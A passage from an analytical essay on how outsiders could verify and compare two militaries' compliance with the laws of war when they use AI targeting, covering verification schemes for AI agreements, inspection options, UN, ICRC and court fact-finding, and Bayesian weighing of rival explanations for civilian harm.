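More recent work on verification focuses on the largest AI systems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks that would work largely independently, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

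The scheme covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. That would include training a leading language model, but not running a small recognition program on a drone like the V2U, which carries a single cheap processor. For the projects it covers, the scheme could confirm which model a developer had trained and whether it had passed an agreed test. If the test measured how well the model told ambulances from military lorries, the result would be relevant to distinction. The result wouldn't show what a headquarters did with the model's advice, or how anyone weighed civilian deaths against military gain.

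Monitoring could also put models, data and code at risk of theft, so Baker and colleagues want the hardware to analyse them without disclosing them. They expect that cheats could get around the hardware layers until engineers solve many open problems. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

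Those layers are probably the most useful for checking compliance with the laws of war. The six officers who described Lavender did roughly what a whistleblower programme would encourage, but without the protection it would give them. Such a programme would be harder to run in countries that imprison people for talking to foreigners, so it would not remove the transparency penalty.

### From no cooperation to joint tests

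The table orders the options by how much cooperation they need. The last column shows which of the six parts of an incident-based claim each option could help establish.

| Option | What the two sides must agree to | What it could help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Nothing | That an attack happened and who carried it out; sometimes that an autonomous weapon contributed |
| Strike declarations | Publish the time and place of their own strikes | Who carried out an attack; the number of strikes needed to compare rates |
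| Sealed records with an intermediary | Seal every record and open some of them later | Whether an attack broke a rule; whether AI contributed |
| Partial weapon inspections | Let inspectors examine selected parts | Whether AI could have fired the weapon |
| Random opening of sealed records | Let inspectors choose which records to open | How often each side breaks a rule |
| Joint tests | Bring systems and operators to the same scenarios | Whether AI could explain a difference between the two sides |

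Kallenborn considers what outsiders could learn without cooperation. Drones that react faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones that adapt together, suggest autonomy, although drones on pre-programmed routes can look similar. He also thinks that a drone without a specialised AI chip almost certainly isn't autonomous. But some air-defence systems select and attack targets using simple rules, so the lack of a chip is weaker evidence than he suggests.

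Opening records at random would help most with comparing the two armies. An inspector could take 200 records from each and count how many show an approval based on an image more than a month old. This sample would reveal a large difference even if one army's mistakes were easier to film. Inspectors would still have to compare attacks in similar settings. Gubrud and Altmann didn't propose this use of the records, and armies would surely resist it because inspectors would see ordinary operations as well as disputed ones.

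In a joint test, two rivals could bring their targeting software to a neutral country and run it on the same 1,000 scenes, which neither army had seen. The organisers would publish only the error rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties with evaluating a rival's AI: making sure it's the right model, keeping both sides' secrets safe and designing a test that measures what it should. Secure chips can run a test that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced state, and say the science of evaluating AI is still at an early stage.

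A hash could help with the first difficulty. Each army would deposit the hash of the software it brought to the test. If engineers later recovered one of that army's drones and could read the files, they could check whether it ran the same version. A mismatch would show that the test result might no longer apply, but it wouldn't prove bad faith, because even a harmless update changes the hash.

The most informative version of the test would include people. Officers from each army would judge half the scenes, chosen at random, with their software and the other half without it. The difference between their results on the two halves would measure what the software added, which records of real strikes can't easily show. The organisers could also give the officers estimates of civilian deaths and ask whether they would attack, which would provide some evidence about proportionality. However, each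 army would probably send its best officers, and they would take more care in front of inspectors than they would at four in the morning on the first day of a war. Their answers would also reveal to a rival how much civilian harm they were prepared to accept.

Cooperation on verification can begin before a treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later included some of its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Military AI changes too fast for a twenty-year programme, so Daley, writing about limits on AI training, recommends short cycles of testing that might begin unofficially.

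Daley also describes a problem that better technology may worsen. A state that fears spying limits what it shows, and its rival, still in doubt, demands more. As AI improves, the rival can learn more from the same data, including data it stored years earlier, so the first state becomes even more cautious. Daley recommends designing each check so that the inspected state can see exactly what inspectors collected and kept. The neutron test came close to this because its detector only counted neutrons and couldn't record much else.

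### The state of the talks

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The United States and Russia abandoned the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 with no successor.

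A second Uppsala study, Wan, Miars and colleagues' *Trust but Quantify*, scored the strictness of verification in 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. START I, New START's predecessor, scored highest at about 59, and the INF Treaty scored 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, despite the extreme danger of biological weapons. The strictest treaties were mostly between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons to demand inspections and similar abilities to carry them out. This is mildly encouraging for comparative claims, which usually concern two rivals. However, Washington and Moscow have the most practice at inspecting each other, and they have just let their last such treaty lapse.

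Even voluntary commitments are losing support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the declaration at the 2024 summit on responsible military AI. According to CIGI, only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its declaration, which the major military powers rejected in February 2026.

The main treaty talks took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

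*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of the UN talks. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The final text says that states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they have until 2028 to do so, and they have not decided whether the result will be legally binding.

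Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2007. They allowed voting, so no country had a veto, and 111 states signed the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and give smaller armies a reason to start sealing their records. But it would give inspectors no access to the American, Russian or Chinese militaries unless those governments joined.

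## Who can judge, and how to weigh the evidence

Nobody has the job of comparing how well two militaries obey the laws of war. Several institutions judge military conduct for other purposes, but those with the best access tend to be the least independent or the least free to publish.

### Governments as judges

A rival's intelligence service often sees the most, because it photographs bases, intercepts orders and takes captured drones apart. But it works for one of the two sides, and the record of such services is mixed. In July 2014 American officials said that a missile fired from separatist-held eastern Ukraine had shot down the airliner MH17, and a Dutch court reached the same conclusion eight years later. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, which a defector had invented. When accused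 of bias, intelligence services reply that they would lose their credibility if they made a false accusation. That is true, but the risk didn't prevent the mistake about Iraq. Releasing something that others can check, such as a satellite image, is a better reply.

Allied governments see less, but they can ask questions and sometimes get answers. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven people working with the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. Australia, which lost a citizen, appointed a special adviser to examine Israel's response and published the findings in DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

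Israel's allies criticised it publicly over the convoy attack, though people often suspect allies of going easy on each other. In August 2026 the Israeli military decided not to open a criminal investigation, after its inquiry found that troops had mistakenly believed Hamas operatives had taken control of the convoy. Israel National News reports that Britain, Canada and Australia sharply criticised the decision. Poland's foreign minister, quoted by Notes from Poland, wrote that a "failure of accountability" was undermining support "in even pro-Israel nations". But all four countries had lost citizens in the attack. Governments seldom press an ally this hard over a strike that killed only local people, so the strikes they complain about are a poor sample of the ally's conduct.

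The attacker's investigators have better access to the evidence than any ally. The Israeli military says its fact-finding body has reviewed about 150 incidents from the war and passed them to military prosecutors. But an army that investigates itself has an obvious interest in the result, and outsiders usually see only the conclusions.

### UN inquiries and the charge of bias

UN inquiries publish far more, but they usually work without the accused state's help. Braverman (2026), in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, counts 79 inquiries that UN bodies have authorised since 1963. Only five had the express consent of the state where the investigation took place.

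Israel has repeatedly accused the UN commission on the Palestinian territories of bias. Metz's *Independent UN-commissioned experts accuse Israel of targeting Gaza children, repeat genocide claim* (2026) reports that the commission accused Israel in June 2026 of deliberately shooting children in Gaza, and that Israel's foreign ministry replied that the commission's purpose was to "single out and vilify Israel". The commission's defenders can point out that it has also made findings against Hamas. JURIST's *UN commission accuses both Israel and Hamas of war crimes* (2024) and AFP's *Palestinians 'trapped' between Israeli forces, settlers and Hamas* (2026) each report a different set.

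That reply is only partly convincing, because a commission can criticise both sides and still demand less evidence against one of them. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli group, makes roughly this accusation in a 48-page report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli group challenges UN commission of inquiry over double standards*. Testing the accusation would require comparing the evidence behind the commission's findings on each side, since counting condemnations wouldn't show how much evidence each one rested on.

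Bias can also enter before an investigation starts, because governments vote on which conflicts the Human Rights Council investigates. States in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have their own procedure for sending experts, and IWPR's *The Moscow Mechanism* reports that they have used it five times over alleged Russian crimes since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. There were good reasons to investigate those allegations, but even honest investigators will produce a lopsided record if governments mostly ask them about one side.

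Braverman's main complaint is that the first members of the UN commission on Ukraine knew human rights law and international criminal law, but none was a specialist in IHL. Braverman also questions the commission's finding that Russian attacks on Chernihiv in 2022 were indiscriminate, because the commission had not seen the information Russian commanders had beforehand, and the commanders might still show that the military advantage outweighed the harm. This is a fair objection to findings on proportionality, but it is weaker here because the commission relied on the type and number of munitions, which hit a much wider area than the apparent target. An attack that uses weapons nobody can aim at a specific military objective is unlawful, however valuable that objective is.

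### The commission that needs permission

Additional Protocol I provides for the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC), the only standing commission with a mandate to investigate alleged violations of IHL. It can open a formal inquiry only if the states involved accept its authority, in advance or for the particular case. Israel has never accepted it in advance, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. After an American aircraft bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the commission offered its services but could not get consent (ICRC, *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, 2018).

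The commission has worked on two cases, both under its separate power to offer "good offices", which it interprets as not requiring every party's consent. In the first, it investigated an explosion that destroyed an OSCE vehicle and killed a paramedic in eastern Ukraine in April 2017. Its team examined the vehicle and the site and concluded that the cause was most likely a Russian-made anti-tank mine, probably laid a day or two earlier. Whoever laid it was probably not targeting the OSCE, which seldom used that track, but laying it was still unlawful because civilians were known to drive there. The mandate did not include deciding who was responsible.

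In the second case, the commission offered its help to the governments whose citizens had died in the attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy, and Poland accepted. The commission delivered its report on 18 October 2024, and the Government of Poland's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025) confirms that the commission's report is confidential.

Braverman thinks the commission's expertise and discretion make accusations of bias less likely. That seems plausible, but two cases are a short record. A hostile state could also complain that the commission is running inquiries under a different name to avoid asking permission. Braverman concedes that the commission's own rules and the treaty's drafting history give this complaint some support. Since the full reports stay secret, outsiders can use the commission's work only when someone publishes a summary, as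 the OSCE did.

### Why the Red Cross publishes no rankings

The ICRC may know more than any other neutral organisation about how armies behave. Its delegates visit prisoners, travel through combat zones without armed protection and talk to commanders on both sides. Armies allow this because they expect the ICRC to raise violations with them in private. ICRC (2016) warns that an army would probably restrict or end delegates' access if it thought their information might be used in court. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted this argument when prosecutors wanted a former ICRC employee to testify, and held that the organisation had an absolute right to withhold the evidence.

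Suppose the ICRC ranked two armies at war, North above South. South would probably stop admitting ICRC delegates, and the captured North soldiers they had been visiting would lose their only outside contact. North might also become more guarded, in case it came second next time.

The ICRC sometimes condemns violations publicly, but only if they are major and likely to recur, if delegates saw them or have reliable evidence, if private approaches have failed, and if publicity would help the victims. The ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) lists these conditions and also rules out acting "as a commission of inquiry".

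Critics mostly accuse the ICRC of silence rather than bias. The Geneva Observer's *The Silent Failure of the International Committee of the Red Cross* criticises it for staying quiet about serious violations in Ukraine. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, replied that giving up confidentiality "will reduce our work in other places". Speaking out may also achieve little. A study of the Bosnian war, described in USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *name and shame campaign* (2015), found that the ICRC's public criticisms did not reduce the killing in the following weeks. This is weak evidence, because the ICRC tended to speak after massacres and 11 of its 13 statements were mild.

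For anyone comparing armies, the practical point is that the ICRC's silence about one of them is not a sign of good behaviour.

### Courts and private investigators

Courts test evidence more thoroughly than anyone else, but they are slow. The judges in the Galić case ruled on the shelling of the football match in Sarajevo ten years after it happened. Some courts also have limited power to apply IHL. In February 2000 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that it could not apply IHL directly, but nine months later it decided that it could still note when an abuse also violated the Geneva Conventions.

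The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin, Benjamin Netanyahu and a Hamas commander, so it doesn't pursue only one camp, though it has been accused of picking on Africans and, more recently, on Israel. But a criminal court has no reason to ask whether the accused person's army behaves better than the enemy's.

Private investigators work faster and show more of their evidence, but they can't compel anyone to talk. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the obstacles in Minab, where outsiders could not reach the school, Iran had shut down the internet and bereaved families feared punishment for speaking. Airwars nevertheless identified 157 of the dead after months of work, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Governments often accuse such groups of political sympathies or of serving their donors.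 The best answer is to publish names, sources and methods, so that sceptics can look for mistakes without trusting the investigators' motives.

Agreement between several judges can be weak evidence if they all rely on the same source. A UN commission report on attacks in the Palestinian territories drew on Airwars' work on the strike that hit the Al Tabi'een school in August 2024, according to Airwars' *U.N. Independent International Commission of Inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory*. The Associated Press also took its count of the Minab dead from Airwars. If a newspaper, a UN body and a monitoring group all give the same figure, a reader should check whether they got it independently.

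### Which inspectors rivals have accepted

Arms control offers a longer record of which judges states will tolerate. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used Uppsala University's data to examine 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among many states, 53 percent of the mechanisms relied on the parties, 26 percent on a body that the treaty created, and 21 percent on an existing outside body.

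Mutual inspection can be very intrusive. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. The arrangement lasted 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Two rival armies would therefore probably rather admit each other's officers than a neutral agency. Everyone else, though, has the least reason to trust what rival officers report. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political, and such institutions ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which investigate suspected violations. But states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron. The data also cover only arrangements that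 states accepted, mostly for counting weapons, so they don't show whether any army would let a rival examine how it chose its targets.

### Weighing rival explanations

A trustworthy judge can still draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Suppose investigators establish that Force B harms more civilians per strike than Force A. The main reason could be that B has worse AI, has looser orders, or fights in harder terrain. An analyst with no other information might start by treating the three as equally likely.

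The higher toll is equally likely under all three explanations, so each keeps its probability of one-third. The toll is as much evidence of bad orders as of bad AI, though many people would see it as evidence of bad AI.

Then someone leaks an order from B's headquarters that permits more civilian deaths per strike. The analyst estimates how likely such a leak would be under each explanation, multiplies each estimate by that explanation's starting probability, and divides each result by their total so that the new probabilities add up to one.

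| Main reason for B's higher toll | Before the leak | Chance of such a leak if this is the reason | Product | After the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse AI | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 1/6 |
| Looser orders | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 2/3 |
| Harder terrain | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 1/6 |

Looser orders are now four times as likely as either alternative. The alternatives each get 0.2 rather than zero because an army with poor software may also have permissive orders that made little difference. If B's enemies could have forged the document, the three numbers should be closer together, since a forger might produce it whatever the truth was.

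Suppose investigators then compare only strikes in cities, and B still does worse. This result is likely if the cause is AI or orders (0.8 each) but unlikely if it is terrain (0.2). The probabilities become about 19 percent for AI, 76 percent for orders and 5 percent for terrain. Nearly ruling out terrain has barely strengthened the case against B's AI, because most of the probability terrain lost went to orders.

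The conclusion also depends on the analyst's starting point. An analyst who began 80 percent sure that B's AI was to blame, with 10 percent on each alternative, would still be about 62 percent sure after the leak. Analysts can reasonably disagree about where to start, and more evidence would shrink that disagreement. But it would not be legitimate to decide only after seeing the leaked order that armies with bad AI leak such orders all the time.

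The calculation also assumes a single main reason. If bad software and loose orders made each other worse, the analyst should list that combination as a fourth explanation.

### Safeguards against motivated judgement

Most people who compare two armies already prefer one of them. Four habits make it harder for that preference to decide the result:

1. Fix the criteria before seeing the evidence, including which measure of harm to use and which strikes to count.
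2. Apply the same test to both sides. One way is to remove the armies' names from case files before lawyers assess them, though experts will recognise some of the attacks.
3. State how confident the conclusion is.
4. Publish the evidence that points the other way.

Airwars' finding on Minab does well on all four. Airwars published its grading method before the war and used it for Iranian, Israeli and American attacks. It described the attack as a "likely" American strike and gave the death toll as a range, 157 to 168. Where its sources disagree, the record includes the conflicting accounts. The finding is about who died and who probably killed them, which is a much narrower claim than that one army is more lawful than another.

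Donald Trump's account of the same strike fails all four. In March he blamed Iran, saying its munitions were inaccurate, but he did not apply that test to American missiles. Days later, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described preliminary findings by the US military that contradicted him. In late June he told reporters he had not read the Pentagon's report but had seen nothing to make him think the United States was responsible. "I don't think it was us," he said. Listeners can infer very little from this hedge about the strength of the evidence, since he had not read the most important part of it and his administration had not released it.

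### How governments use the comparison

Some officials use a comparative claim to argue for moving faster. NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because it expected any Russian or Chinese promise to be empty. Even if it is right, the more careful side should not necessarily hurry, because any advantage it has comes from testing and review, which usually suffer first when a military rushes.

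Governments also want to look lawful to their allies. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that legal restraint has been a source of Western strength for eighty years and that careless use of AI in targeting could squander it. Summers adds that obeying the law isn't enough. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still split a coalition, so an army could have the better legal record and still lose its allies.

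Governments can also use the comparison to deflect accusations. When the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, the White House answered that only Iran had committed war crimes. Iran has also exploited the dead of Minab. Its team at the ceasefire talks called itself "Minab 168", while people in the area were reportedly being detained for trying to contact foreign media. Braverman notes that accusing the enemy of systematically breaking the law is useful propaganda for every belligerent.

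None of this changes what either side owes civilians. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to respect the law "in all circumstances", and Article 51 of Additional Protocol I provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. North may not shell a bakery because South shelled one. South's conduct can change which targets are lawful. For example, if South turns a school into a command post, North may lawfully attack it, but it must still weigh the harm to any children inside.

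### Whether to compare at all

The best argument for comparing militaries is that the law requires armies to take all feasible precautions, and comparison helps show what is feasible. Commanders often say that a check would have been impossible in the time available. That excuse is much harder to believe if another army routinely makes the same check in similar conditions. A comparison can also give reformers inside a military something specific to ask for, such as a rule against approving targets from images more than a month old.

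Arms transfers are a second reason. The ICRC interprets the duty to ensure respect for IHL as forbidding states to give concrete help that enables or facilitates violations, so a government that exports drones or targeting software needs some view of how the buyer will use them. This is mainly a judgement about one buyer, because another military's worse record doesn't make a buyer that bombs clinics a suitable customer. The exporter needs a comparison only when choosing between buyers or deciding whether a buyer has improved.

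However, a public ranking rewards secrecy because of the transparency penalty, and it gives the winner an excuse to stop improving. It would also get more attention than its reliability justifies, since newspapers will report which army came first and leave out the margin of error. These objections are strong enough to rule out an overall league table on present evidence. They are much weaker against a comparison of one precaution, especially between allies, who can share records they would not show an enemy. For example, Britain and the United States could compare how often each rechecks a target file before a strike, without either having to claim that its AI is more lawful.
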